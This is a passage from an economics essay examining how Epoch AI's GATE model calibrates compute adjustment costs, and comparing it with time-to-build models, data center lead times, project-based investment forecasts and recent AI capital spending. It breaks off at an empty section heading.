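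This inference confuses a delay with a cost. A two-year construction time limits how soon a new fab adds capacity, but it does not determine how much more it costs to build ten fabs at once than to build one. The parameter $a$ measures only that difference in cost. The documentation describes $1/a$ as the rate at which the stock can grow before adjustment costs become significant. With $a = 2$ that rate is 50 percent a year, at which the default formula, with its exponent of 4, already makes the next chip eight times as expensive, compared with twice as expensive under a quadratic cost. The meaning of the timescale $a$ therefore depends on the exponent, and a value that suits one exponent does not suit another.

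The exponent is less well supported. Epoch AI argues that the supply of chips is probably very inelastic because it depends on fabs, data centers and lithography machines that take years to add. It concludes that compute should have a substantially higher exponent than ordinary capital, whose exponent is 2, and sets a range of 3 to 5 with a default of 4. The argument supports a steeper cost but not any particular exponent, and neither the paper nor the documentation estimates it from data.

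Within those ranges, the cost of the next unit when the gross growth rate is 100 percent varies more than a hundredfold:

| | a = 1 year | a = 2 years | a = 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ = 3 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| χ = 4 | 8 | 27 | 125 |
| χ = 5 | 16 | 81 | 625 |

Converting GATE's defaults into an elasticity of supply lets us compare them with the estimates of Goolsbee and of House and Shapiro. At the replacement pace, a 1 percent higher price increases the supply of hardware in GATE by about 0.9 percent. That is close to Goolsbee's estimate of around 1, which later work undermined, and far below House and Shapiro's 10 to 20. The elasticity falls to 0.5 when gross growth reaches 100 percent, and approaches one third as growth becomes very fast. AI chips may well belong near the low end of these estimates, but GATE's defaults put them there even before a boom begins.

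For ordinary capital, Epoch AI chose a value of 1 year, citing two studies. Charlotta Groth's 2005 study found values of roughly 1 to 3 years for the British economy between 1970 and 2000. Epoch AI puts the estimates in the other study, by Groth and Khan, at between 0.1 and 10. That study is a poor match because Groth and Khan estimated the cost of changing the level of investment, whereas GATE's cost depends on investment relative to the capital stock.

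The 30 percent depreciation rate for compute is the failure rate in the study of 18,688 GPUs mentioned earlier. The paper also cites obsolescence but does not include it in the calculation.

The documentation also contains an error about the size of the costs. To explain the timescale, it takes $a = 1$ year and a quadratic cost, and states that investing 100 percent of the current stock in a year loses around 70 percent of the investment to adjustment costs. The formula gives a loss of only 27 percent. If spending equals the value of the stock, then $x + x^2/2 = 1$, so $x$ is 0.73 and owners get hardware worth 73 percent of what they spend. The writer may have mistaken the share that remains for the share lost, or the figure may be left over from an exponent of 4, which with $a = 1$ loses 73 percent when owners double their stock. The error doesn't affect the simulations, but it will mislead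 users who rely on the remark to choose a timescale.

### A test against recent growth

Epoch AI does not publish a comparison of its formula with recent growth in compute, but the comparison takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Estimates based largely on chip sales put that growth at roughly 2.2-fold to 3.4-fold a year. In continuous time, which the formula uses, these are net growth rates of 79 and 122 percent. Adding 30 percent for depreciation gives gross rates of 109 and 152 percent. The cost of the next unit is then

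$$(1 + 2 \times 1.09)^3 \approx 32 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1 + 2 \times 1.52)^3 \approx 66$$

With an ordinary price of $30,000, GATE's calibration implies that one more H100 would have cost about $1 million to $2 million, far more than buyers paid. The average cost, which total spending reflects, would have been 12 to 22 times the ordinary price.

The result holds even without depreciation, when the next chip would still cost 17 to 41 times its ordinary price. Using continuous time does not exaggerate the result either. GATE's solver works in one-year steps, and if each year's purchases arrive in a single step, the same growth requires gross rates of 150 to 270 percent and the multiple rises to between 64 and 262. Even the lowest-cost setting in Epoch AI's ranges, with $\chi = 3$ and $a = 1$, makes the next chip four to six times as expensive. At the slower growth rate and with an exponent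 of 4, $a$ would have to be about three months to keep the multiple down to 2.

The formula also counts any premium for speed twice. Epoch AI set $H$ to what customers were paying for an H100, about $30,000 in the paper and $40,000 in the documentation. Chips were scarce and the stock was already growing at the rates just described, so those prices already included whatever premium suppliers could charge for speed. If $30,000 is instead treated as the cost of the next unit at recent growth rates, with the premium included, dividing by 32 or 66 gives an ordinary price of between $450 and $950. That is hard to believe for a device that needs an advanced processor, high-speed memory and complex packaging, however large Nvidia's profit margin is.

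$I_Q$ covers more than chips. GATE counts fabs and data centers as compute investment, and the paper notes that a large installation also needs cooling, power equipment and fast connections. A chip's price excludes many of these costs. But a building and its cooling are ordinary costs of every installation, whether it is built quickly or slowly, so they belong in $H$. They would also have to cost many times as much as the chips inside to explain a multiple of 12.

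### How large is the stock at the start?

If the formula makes growth so expensive, how does GATE produce fast growth at all? Part of the answer seems to be the starting stock. The defaults put the computing power available for running AI at the beginning of 2025 at $10^{28}$ operations a year, and a dollar of hardware buys $10^{18}$ operations a year. The documentation lists no other figure for the initial stock. If the program uses this one, all the world's AI hardware is worth

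$$\frac{10^{28}}{10^{18}} = 10^{10}\ \text{dollars},$$

or $10 billion. Yet the default for annual spending on compute at the same date is $200 billion, twenty times as much.

Epoch AI got $10^{28}$ by taking two estimates of the total stock, about $10^{29}$ and $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations a year, and cutting them by about a factor of ten because AI developers could not use all of that theoretical capacity. But the model counts new hardware at its full theoretical speed, because $H$ comes from the H100's advertised performance. An old chip therefore counts for about a tenth of an identical new one. Without the cut, the stock would be worth $100 billion to $300 billion. Epoch AI's later count of more than 15 million H100 equivalents supports the uncut estimates. That count equals about $4.7 \times 10^{29}$ operations a year, and dividing by a year of growth at recent rates gives between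 1.4 and $2.1 \times 10^{29}$ at the start of 2025.

Since adjustment costs depend on purchases relative to the stock, this choice matters a great deal. The table shows what $200 billion a year buys under the default formula:

| Starting stock (operations per year) | Replacement value | Gross growth rate | Net growth rate | Cost of next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{28}$ (default) | $10 billion | 128% | 98% | 45 |
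| $10^{29}$ | $100 billion | 52% | 22% | 8 |
| $3 \times 10^{29}$ | $300 billion | 29% | −1% | 4 |

With the default stock, a continuously compounded net rate of 98 percent means 2.7-fold growth a year, in the middle of the recent range. With a realistic stock, the same spending produces modest growth or none. Growing a $100 billion stock 2.2-fold in a year would cost about $1.3 trillion, more than three times what the five big companies spent in 2025 on everything from servers to warehouses.

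The small stock and the steep cost offset each other, and the formula fits the growth data better than one might expect. If spending rises 69 percent in the second year, as it did at the five companies in 2025, and hardware improves at GATE's default rate, the formula gives 2.5 times as much new computing power as in the first year. This matches the growth of chip sales that Epoch AI reports, so a comparison of growth rates alone would give no reason to object to the calibration.

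The formula still gets the quantities wrong. It implies that $200 billion of spending in the first year buys hardware with an ordinary price of $12.8 billion, or about 430,000 H100s, and that the other 94 percent goes to adjustment costs. Without those costs, $200 billion would buy 6.7 million H100s at $30,000 each. Real budgets also have to cover buildings and power, but these do not cost fifteen times as much as the hardware. The formula's fit to the gradual path companies actually took is also little evidence that it holds for the sudden jump that GATE's planner chooses, to a hundred times the old level of spending.

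### What the planner chooses

Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* in March 2025 reported that compute investment could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. It acknowledged that the model's default run unrealistically devotes 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI immediately. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion and the default forecast of world economic growth in 2027 at 23 percent.

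Potlogea and Ho argue that the planner accepts the steep costs of speed because the potential gain is so large. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and in the model AI can eventually do all of their work, so bringing full automation forward by six months could be worth roughly $25 trillion. With that much to gain, the planner is willing to pay several hundred times the price of a chip, especially when the multiple applies to a stock worth only $10 billion.

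Part of the $25 trillion goes to research on chips and software. If the full amount went into hardware, the default formula would give a gross growth rate of about 545 percent. At ordinary prices the hardware would cost about $54 billion, and adjustment costs would consume 99.8 percent of the money. GATE treats these adjustment costs entirely as output used up. In a real chip shortage, part of the high price would be profit for suppliers, so for a given markup GATE overstates society's loss from building fast.

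The formula also adds no charge for a sudden change in total spending itself, so the planner can raise investment a hundredfold in the first period. Epoch AI acknowledges in its documentation that investment near the start of a simulation can differ greatly from what companies are spending, because the solver optimizes the path from the first year onward.

Potlogea and Ho call the growth forecasts "far too aggressive to be plausible" and think 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They are unsure why investment in the model is so far above actual investment. Their possible reasons include future regulation or taxes, the cost of robots for physical work, and investors' reluctance to bet on something unfamiliar. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They still take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The calibration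 weakens that inference, because the inference depends on how much computing power a given investment buys, and GATE gets this wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### What the add-ons change

Epoch AI built three optional settings to make the results less extreme. The research wedge, mentioned earlier, models a planner who undervalues research. Another setting makes investors uncertain how much work AI will ever be able to do. The third prevents workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

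Potlogea and Ho tried a wedge of 10, which divides effective research input by ten, and found that initial investment barely changed. This makes sense if most of the money goes into hardware, which the wedge does not affect. They then added investors who think there is a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. Together, the two settings reduced initial AI investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, which is still more than $16 trillion a year. With all three settings on, world output grows 12 percent a year by the time AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and growth still exceeds 30 percent around full automation.

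None of the three settings changes the cost of building quickly. The cost formula also helps explain why cutting investment has so little effect. If all the money went into hardware, cutting investment from 24 to 15 percent of output would reduce spending by more than a third but the gross growth rate of the compute stock by only about an eighth, because the last trillions spent add very little compute.

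### Tests that nobody has published

Changing $\chi$ and $a$ would be a more direct test. The paper invites users of the online version to try severe adjustment costs or a breakthrough in chipmaking that flattens them, but Epoch AI's published comparisons do not isolate either parameter. According to the documentation, the parameters that matter most in Epoch AI's experience are the computing power needed for full automation, how early partial automation begins, and the returns to research on hardware and software. Epoch AI promises a fuller sensitivity analysis. The online version's preset scenarios with high or low values change many parameters together. The paper's list of parameters that can cause problems for the solver includes neither $\chi$ nor $a$, so the test should be easy to run. It would be most informative with a larger starting stock as well, but that change would also give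 the planner more computing power from the outset, so its effect on economic growth is hard to guess.

Two outside economists, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, varied other settings in GATE's online version in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Both put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that the world could overcome so many adjustment frictions in two years, citing housing and clinical trials. When he changed the range of computing power over which automation happens, the growth surge came only a year later, in 2028 instead of 2027. Benzell chose the highest permitted requirement for full automation and still got 10 percent growth within a decade. He would rather let users fix the share of income that the world saves. This would prevent the planner from moving a fifth of world output into AI overnight, but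 by limiting the money available, without changing the cost of investing quickly.

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised the model and recommended publication, but called some of its assumptions, including those about adjustment costs, controversial. Golub asked Epoch AI to explain the reasoning behind its formulas, perhaps above all the one for capital adjustment costs. The compute formula needs explaining even more, because its exponent of 4 lacks the track record of the quadratic cost, which economists have used for decades and whose faults they know. Golub added that modelling has to start somewhere, and that a written formula gives critics something definite to argue about.

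The paper lists the adjustment cost of compute among its highly uncertain inputs. Both $\chi$ and $a$ stay fixed for the whole simulation, and another reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, could not tell whether AI in the model can ever change how fast fabs are built. The paper also names electricity supply and advanced chip manufacturing as limits that the cost formula may not fully capture. The formula assigns a finite cost to any speed of growth, so a planner with enough money can always get the hardware that year, even if the power lines and fabs it depends on would take longer to build.

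## How do construction lead times enter a model, and how do they differ from rising costs?

Under a rule called time to build, capital ordered now becomes productive only after a set number of periods, whatever the buyer offers.

### Projects in stages

Prescott and Kydland (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, used this rule to help explain business cycles in the postwar United States. In their model every project passes through $J$ stages, one per period. If $s_{j,t}$ is the amount of capital that is $j$ periods from completion, then

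$$s_{j,t+1} = s_{j+1,t}, \qquad K_{t+1} = (1-\delta)K_t + s_{1,t}, \qquad I_t = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\phi_j\, s_{j,t}$$

The first equation moves every project forward by one stage. The second adds only finished projects to the stock. The third gives total spending, where $\phi_j$ is the share of a project's cost that falls in stage $j$. Prescott and Kydland used four quarterly stages with 25% of the cost in each.

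Unfinished projects make the model harder to solve. In a frictionless model, the current capital stock is enough to work out what happens next. With time to build, the model must also track how much capital is at each stage of construction. Each of these amounts is a state variable, and a two-year build in a monthly model adds 23 of them. Unfinished projects are also commitments, because firms in the model cannot change the size of a project once they have started it.

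In their 1996 model, Lawrence Christiano and Richard Todd moved most of a project's spending to its later stages, since designs and permits take time but cost little. They called the early stage "time to plan". For data centers, it lasts about as long as construction. In a 2025 Federal Reserve staff paper, *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues found that American projects took an average of 11 months to go from plan to construction and another 9 months to finish. For projects worth over $250 million, the averages were 15 and 20 months.

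Suppose the firms from earlier, whose desired stock jumps from 100 units to 300, face both delays. Building takes two years with half the cost in each, planning adds a third year at no cost, and money tied up in construction earns no interest.

| Year after the news | Spending, no delay | Spending, two-year build | Stock at year's end, two-year build | Spending, with planning year | Stock at year's end, with planning year |
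|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 125 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 150 | 300 | 125 | 100 |
| 2 | 75 | 75 | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| 3 | 75 | 75 | 300 | 75 | 300 |

The delays postpone the new capacity and spread out the payments, but firms still commit to all 225 units at once. The model doesn't account for the limited supply of builders for all those projects. A realistic model therefore needs a rising cost or a capacity limit as well as a delay.

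### What money can buy

With a fixed delay, a firm cannot get its capital sooner by paying more, as it can with a convex adjustment cost. In the example, existing hardware becomes much more valuable during the wait because productivity triples while the stock stays the same. With the production function used earlier, the yearly earnings of the last dollar of hardware rise from 40 cents to about 83 cents. Marginal q is therefore high for two years, and the firm cannot lower it by spending more.

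Real construction delays fall somewhere between fixed lead times and rising costs. In *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, Fernandes and Rigato (2025) treat building time as partly a choice, with firms able to finish sooner but paying more for each further gain in speed. Their example is the Pentagon, which the US government built at great speed during the Second World War for $63 million, against a budget of $35 million.

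Fernandes and Rigato used Indian construction projects to test whether credit affects how fast firms build. From 2015 India's central bank made commercial banks set aside more money against bad loans, which left some banks with less to lend. Firms more exposed to this reduction in lending finished projects already under way sooner, which should not have happened if technology alone determined building times. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the rate of completion by 6 percent and cut new starts by 7.5 percent. They argue that scarce credit makes firms impatient for income, so firms speed up nearly complete projects, which can provide it soon, and postpone the rest.

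In their model, investment is 30 percent more volatile when firms can choose the building time than when it is fixed. A modeller who fixes the building time will therefore understate how much builders can do in a boom, though only on projects they have already begun.

The delay also depends on what firms are building. *Investment and Time to Plan* (Himmelberg, del Boca and colleagues, 2005) found clear evidence of two to three years of time to build for Italian firms' structures, but none beyond one period for equipment. This suggests that firms must decide on a data center's shell much earlier than on the servers inside it, provided that the servers are available to buy.

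### When the two look alike

The fixed-length version of time to build had a mixed reception. Sumru Altug's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) estimated a very similar model and found that it left much of the variation in structures and equipment investment unexplained. Geert Rouwenhorst later showed that the delay barely changed how the model economy responded to productivity shocks, apart from adding unrealistic cycles.

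Lucca (2006), in *Essays in Investment and Macroeconomics*, revived the idea with two changes, which are that firms run many projects that are more useful together than alone and that each project finishes at an uncertain date. Each period, a firm can choose a new size only for the types of project that have just finished. It does not make these enormous to compensate for the others, because a giant building is of little use while the equipment it needs is still on the old scale. Investment therefore responds gradually to good news.

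Lucca proved that this model behaves, to a first approximation, exactly like one in which firms pay a cost for changing their level of investment. If each project has a probability $p$ of finishing in a given year, the equivalent cost parameter is

$$\kappa = \frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon\left[1-(1-p)/R\right]}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how easily one project substitutes for another and $R$ is one plus the interest rate. With Lucca's values of 2 for $\varepsilon$ and 1.08 for $R$, projects that last a year and a half on average give a $\kappa$ of 0.36. Projects that last two years give 0.93. An economist who sees only total investment cannot tell whether firms are waiting for builders or paying for speed.

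The equivalence holds only for small movements around a steady state, and an AI compute stock that doubles every year is far from one. It also does not extend to the standard q model, in which investment jumps as soon as news arrives. Tsoukalas starts from the standard theory's prediction that a firm's market value and its investment respond at the same time. With time to build, they respond at different times, because the stock market can revalue a firm within hours but construction takes longer.

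Construction delays can distort the standard regression of investment on q. Lucca simulated firms with time to build, then ran that regression as if the delay did not exist. As economists had found in real data, adjustment costs looked far too large and past values of q seemed to matter. Cash flow also seemed to matter, even though the simulated firms could finance everything they wanted. Similar regressions on AI companies could make a slow construction schedule look like a financing problem.

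Individual projects would provide better evidence. If rising costs are the limit, a buyer who pays a premium gets an earlier opening date. If the limit is a true delay, the premium at most moves that buyer ahead of someone else.

### Steady growth under a fixed delay

A fixed delay does not cap growth. Builders can sustain any pace as long as they start enough projects early enough. If completions grow by a factor $G$ each year and building takes $L$ years, today's starts must equal the completions of $L$ years from now:

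$$\text{starts today} = G^{L} \times \text{completions today}$$

At 2.2-fold growth and a two-year build, starts must be $2.2^2$, or about 4.8, times completions.

| Growth of completions per year | One-year build | Two-year build | Three-year build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 2.2-fold | 2.2 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| 3.4-fold | 3.4 | 11.6 | 39.3 |

The projects under way, which are this year's and last year's starts, then total seven times the year's completions. If spending on each project is spread evenly over the two years, builders spend about 3.5 times the value of what opens that year. Comparing capital expenditure with newly opened capacity would therefore make the industry look wasteful even if every project were on schedule.

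Starts have to grow at the same rate as completions. MSCI's *Capital Trends* (2026) reports that American data center starts, excluding data centers that companies build for themselves, exceeded 12,000 megawatts in 2025, more than double the 2024 level. That is roughly the growth a 2.2-fold path requires, though megawatts don't measure computing power.

Because of the delay, builders must forecast demand, and errors compound over the length of the build. Suppose they start projects expecting the need for new capacity to grow 2.2-fold a year. If it grows only 1.3-fold a year, then two years later they complete 4.8 units for every 1.7 that customers want. If it grows threefold a year, customers want 9 units and get 4.8, and rents stay high until later projects open.

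Cancelling projects already under construction does little to relieve a glut. Suppose the expected value of a data center falls to 60 percent of its full cost. No firm would start building it at that value, but a firm that has already paid half the cost will finish it, because the remaining 50 percent is less than the 60 percent the completed data center is worth. The excess capacity still gets built, and firms adjust by starting fewer new projects.

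A data center builder can commit less money on a long-range forecast by ordering chips late. Brandsaas and colleagues put the building at about 30 percent of the investment and the high-tech equipment at 70 percent. If chips take half a year to arrive, as Epoch AI has estimated, the builder can commit most of the budget using a six-month forecast, and needs the two-year forecast mainly for the shell and its power supply. Chipmakers can't delay most of their investment this way because they need years to add a fab.

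### Delays that lengthen with scale

The outcome is different if larger projects take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that this would soon slow the growth of compute. As a developer's investment rises, it runs into new kinds of work, each with its own lead time:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
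| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI summarized the pattern as roughly one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. It also argued that investors would expand perhaps tenfold, wait to see what that earned, and then decide again, rather than risk a thousandfold expansion in one step. Longer lead times would therefore also lengthen the wait between decisions.

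The one-year rule has a simple consequence. Suppose developers plan for compute to grow by $g$ powers of ten a year, so that a project they begin in year $\tau$ has size $10^{g\tau}$. Its lead time is $L_0 + g\tau$, where $L_0$ is the lead time of the project begun in year zero, and it opens in year

$$t = \tau + L_0 + g\tau = L_0 + (1+g)\,\tau$$

Each year of planning takes $1+g$ years to turn into working hardware, so completed compute grows by only

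$$\frac{g}{1+g}$$

powers of ten a year. Planned growth of 3.4-fold a year is 0.53 powers of ten, which becomes 0.35, or about 2.2-fold. However ambitious the plans, completed compute cannot grow faster than tenfold a year. This is an illustration, and it assumes that developers keep to their planned schedule without waiting for results. If they did wait for each tenfold step to open before committing to the next, growth would be 3.2-fold a year at a two-year lead time and 1.7-fold at four and a half years.

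Epoch AI applied its argument to OpenAI, which it estimated had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase in scale gives a shorter delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 powers of ten, which adds 1.8 years and moves the date to around 2032 or 2033. Epoch AI's date is later because it lets the delays accumulate as the scale grows.

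Larger projects take longer to build, but estimates of how much longer vary. From the Federal Reserve data, Brandsaas and colleagues estimate that construction takes $19.15 + 2.15\ln V$ months, where $V$ is the project's value in billions of dollars, so a tenfold larger project takes about 5 months longer. This estimate excludes planning and rests mostly on projects far smaller than the newest campuses. The increase is steeper among Fernandes and Rigato's Indian projects, where a tenfold higher cost goes with about 50 percent more time, or an extra year on a two-year build. However, delays can themselves raise a project's cost, which would exaggerate that link. Epoch AI also thought an increase of only 4 months for a tenfold larger project was plausible.

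| Basis for the slope | Extra time per tenfold increase | Planned 3.4-fold growth becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's best guess | 12 months | 2.2-fold |
| Indian projects, starting from a two-year build | 12 months | 2.2-fold |
| American data centers, construction only | 5 months | 2.7-fold |
| Epoch AI's lower figure | 4 months | 2.8-fold |

Build times vary too much between projects to confirm any one slope. xAI built its Colossus data center, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Hyperion campus would take four to five years. According to CoStar's *Data center spending hits record levels in 2026* (2026), the average American data center more than doubled in size between 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, to nearly 700,000 square feet. But even the one-year rule adds less than four months for a doubling, which ordinary variation between projects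 would easily hide.

The predicted pause between steps has not appeared. Guckes and Bell (2026), in *July 2026 Data Center Report*, count $58.1 billion of American data center construction starts from January to May 2026, more than four times the total for the same months of 2025. Developers began these projects before many of the earlier campuses had opened, and so before anyone knew what those campuses could earn. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures also show chip sales still growing 2.5-fold a year. Any slowdown in sales from longer construction would come later, because most chips sold in 2026 go into buildings that developers planned at least a year earlier.

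The rule also fits a single project better than a whole industry. Ten $10 billion campuses can be built as quickly as one if there are enough builders and transformers for all of them. Total compute can therefore grow without any project getting bigger, until further growth requires something that comes only in large units, such as a new fab.

### A forecast from project plans

Construction lead times help forecasters because this year's plans show next year's investment. Brandsaas and colleagues used this to forecast American data center investment with records from Dodge Construction Network, a company that tracks construction projects. The records run from 2003 to September 2025. They contain about $7 billion of new data center plans a year from 2019 to 2022, almost $300 billion in 2024, and over $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

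The method is a time-to-build model that also allows for developers abandoning projects. The simulation drops planned data centers at random at the historical abandonment rate of 33 percent, starts the rest after the usual planning time, and spreads each project's cost evenly over its construction. Averaged over a thousand runs, investment rose from a yearly rate of $60 billion in late 2024 to $180 billion in late 2025 and $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. For that quarter, nine in ten runs fell between $240 billion and $450 billion. Most of the spread comes from a few giant projects, such as OpenAI's Stargate, which are dropped in some runs but not others.

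The national accounts have no single line for data centers, so checking the forecast requires combining several figures. Brandsaas and colleagues add spending on the buildings to business spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026), computer investment rose from a yearly rate of $186 billion in late 2024 to $326 billion in late 2025. Brandsaas and colleagues' $60 billion starting point implies a trend of roughly $160 billion, which puts computer investment in late 2025 about $166 billion above trend. Adding data center construction, which was running at about $54 billion that autumn, brings the total to about $220 billion, well above the forecast of $180 billion.

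The evidence for mid-2026 is less consistent. Peck (2026), in *Data center boom stays red-hot*, reports that construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October after rising at least 8 percent in each of five months, which implies a rate of no more than about $72 billion in May. Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, notes that these Census Bureau figures exclude servers and racks, so the result depends mostly on equipment.

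*More of the Same*, a late-July note from the investment firm First Trust, gives two figures that imply very different growth in equipment investment. The first is that shipments of computers and communications equipment were up 23 percent on the year. If computer investment grew at that rate, total data center investment in the second quarter was about $220 billion, below nearly all the simulations. But the usual shipments survey covers American factories, and Brandsaas and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of the equipment is imported. The note also puts the big technology companies' capital expenditure for 2026 at almost $700 billion, some $300 billion more than in 2025. If computer investment grew in proportion, the total was about $350 billion, close to the forecast. The second estimate is more believable because it includes imported servers, although it also includes spending abroad.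 Using First Trust's figure for growth in data center construction, also 23 percent, would lower both totals by about $20 billion.

Beyond a year, the forecast depends on plans that developers have not yet made. If new plans arrive at a quarter of their 2024–2025 pace, investment in late 2027 is about $360 billion a year. It is about $610 billion if they arrive at the same pace, and about $930 billion at double that pace. If buildings make up 30 percent of total investment, the rate of construction in October 2026 already implied about $350 billion a year, so the lowest scenario would mean almost no further growth.

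The surge in starts in early 2026 is weak evidence about which scenario is right, since it mostly reflects plans from 2025. Evidence on newer plans is thin. FloorDaily's *Dodge Momentum Index Down 7.3% in Feb. on Commercial Planning Slowdown* (2026) reports a dip after a surge in late 2025, but that index covers all commercial and institutional building. Dodge still expected construction spending to accelerate in 2027. Brandsaas and colleagues calculate that if developers abandoned 45 percent of projects instead of 33 percent, average investment would be 18 percent lower. Longer construction times would instead delay the same spending.

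## Why did AI investment accelerate when the standard cost model predicts a burst that fades?

With quadratic adjustment costs, a single piece of good news makes firms expand fastest on the first day and then slow down. But the combined capital expenditure of the biggest AI investors stayed near $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, then rose 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025. It would rise another 98 percent in 2026, according to the forecasts that Wachter and Wachter had collected by June 2026.

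### The spending figures, brought up to date

Wachter and Wachter took the figures up to 2025 from annual reports and most of the 2026 figures from management forecasts. No company had given a number for 2027, so they estimated it from signed customer contracts, leases that had not yet started and recent growth. Guidance has since moved up:

| Capital expenditure, $ billions | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, guidance by October | 2027, June estimate |
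|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 180 | 200 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 135 | 140 | 195 |
| Oracle | 65 | about 80 | 105 |
| Total | 755 | about 810 | 1,090 |

The October figures for the first four companies are their spending guidance, or its midpoint where they gave a range, as compiled from third-quarter results in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Oracle's fiscal year ends in May. It expects to spend $90–95 billion in the current fiscal year (Holloway, *Oracle Q1 Results*, 2026), and *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports $28.5 billion for the first quarter. If Oracle met its $50 billion target for the previous fiscal year and spends the rest of this year's budget evenly, it will have spent about $80 billion in the twelve months to November 2026.

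The companies still have not given figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies other than Oracle will probably spend a trillion dollars in total, close to the $985 billion in the June estimates. Wachter and Wachter enter $105 billion for Oracle, but their workings average one year at $68 billion and another at about $90 billion, which gives roughly $80 billion. Oracle's new guidance still makes $105 billion plausible.

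Mismatched accounting years exaggerate the jump in 2026. Microsoft's 2025 figure covers the year that ended in June 2025, and Oracle's covers the year that ended in May. Their 2026 figures cover roughly the calendar year, so the series skips about six months of fast growth. According to the quarterly numbers in Wachter and Wachter's appendix, Microsoft spent about $83 billion and Oracle about $35 billion in calendar 2025, compared with $65 billion and $21 billion in the series. Using calendar-year spending for 2025 lowers the forecast growth for 2026 from 98 to 83 percent, still faster than in 2025. By Fitzgerald's count, four companies together spent 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

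### From spending to a productivity jump

Wachter and Wachter assume that managers do not knowingly invest at a loss, so the amount they spend reveals how productive they expect the hardware to be. If productivity rises by a factor $m$ just before 2024, the desired stock in their frictionless model also rises by $m$, and four years of spending come to

$$2{,}452 = 620\,\left[\,0.25 + (m-1) + 3\times 0.25\,m\,\right]$$

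in billions of dollars. The first term in the brackets replaces the first year's losses, the second closes the whole gap, and the third replaces losses on the larger stock for three more years. The solution is $m = 2.69$, which puts the desired stock at about $1,670 billion.

This measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong. It also depends on the depreciation rate. Lowering the rate from 25 to 15 percent raises the starting stock and reduces the jump to about 2.2. The same formula applied to individual companies gives values from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

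A more serious problem is that the formula puts all the catching up in 2024, so firms spend three years replacing hardware they had not actually bought yet. Applying the law of motion year by year to actual and estimated spending gives a stock of about $2,160 billion at the end of 2027, which is 3.5 times the starting stock and 30 percent above the level firms supposedly wanted. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the late timing of the spending would raise the productivity factor to between 3.4 and 5.0.

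### The mismatch in numbers

Suppose firms start with $620 billion of hardware, want $1,670 billion, and close one third of the remaining gap each year. In 2024 they spend $155 billion on replacement and about $350 billion on expansion. After that, expansion shrinks faster than replacement grows, so total spending falls.

| Year | Spending under the one-third rule | Actual or estimated spending | Stock at start, from actual spending | Actual gross growth rate |
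|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 504 | 226 | 620 | 36% |
| 2025 | 475 | 381 | 691 | 55% |
| 2026 | 456 | 755 | 899 | 84% |
| 2027 | 443 | 1,090 | 1,429 | 76% |

Raising the productivity jump to a factor of about 3.5 makes the model's four-year total match the data, but predicted spending still falls, from $664 billion to $574 billion.

Slower adjustment helps a little. If firms close a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap each year, then

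$$I_{t+1} - I_t = (\delta - \lambda)\,(K_{t+1} - K_t)$$

so spending rises whenever $\lambda$ is below the depreciation rate, because the growing stock needs more replacement. But the rise can never exceed 25 percent of the previous year's net addition. Firms added a net $71 billion in 2024, so spending could have risen by at most $18 billion in 2025. It rose by $155 billion.

Wachter and Wachter reject quadratic costs because, after a single shock, such costs produce a "decelerating path regardless of the adjustment speed". They leave open how to model an industry in which manufacturing lead times and power supply matter so much. As a stopgap, they use the one-third rule from 2029.

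The model uses the one-third rule to moderate the drop in investment after the boom. In 2028, firms see an even chance of another productivity jump in each of the next two years, which raises the desired stock to $2,966 billion. If no jump comes and the odds then drop to 4 percent a year, the desired stock falls to $1,763 billion. Without frictions, firms would have to get rid of about $460 billion of hardware in one year. Under the one-third rule, they would keep buying, at about $340 billion. The choice of one third doesn't affect the desired stock, so the model's long-run results don't depend on it. But the rule doesn't explain the acceleration before 2028.

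### More good news each year

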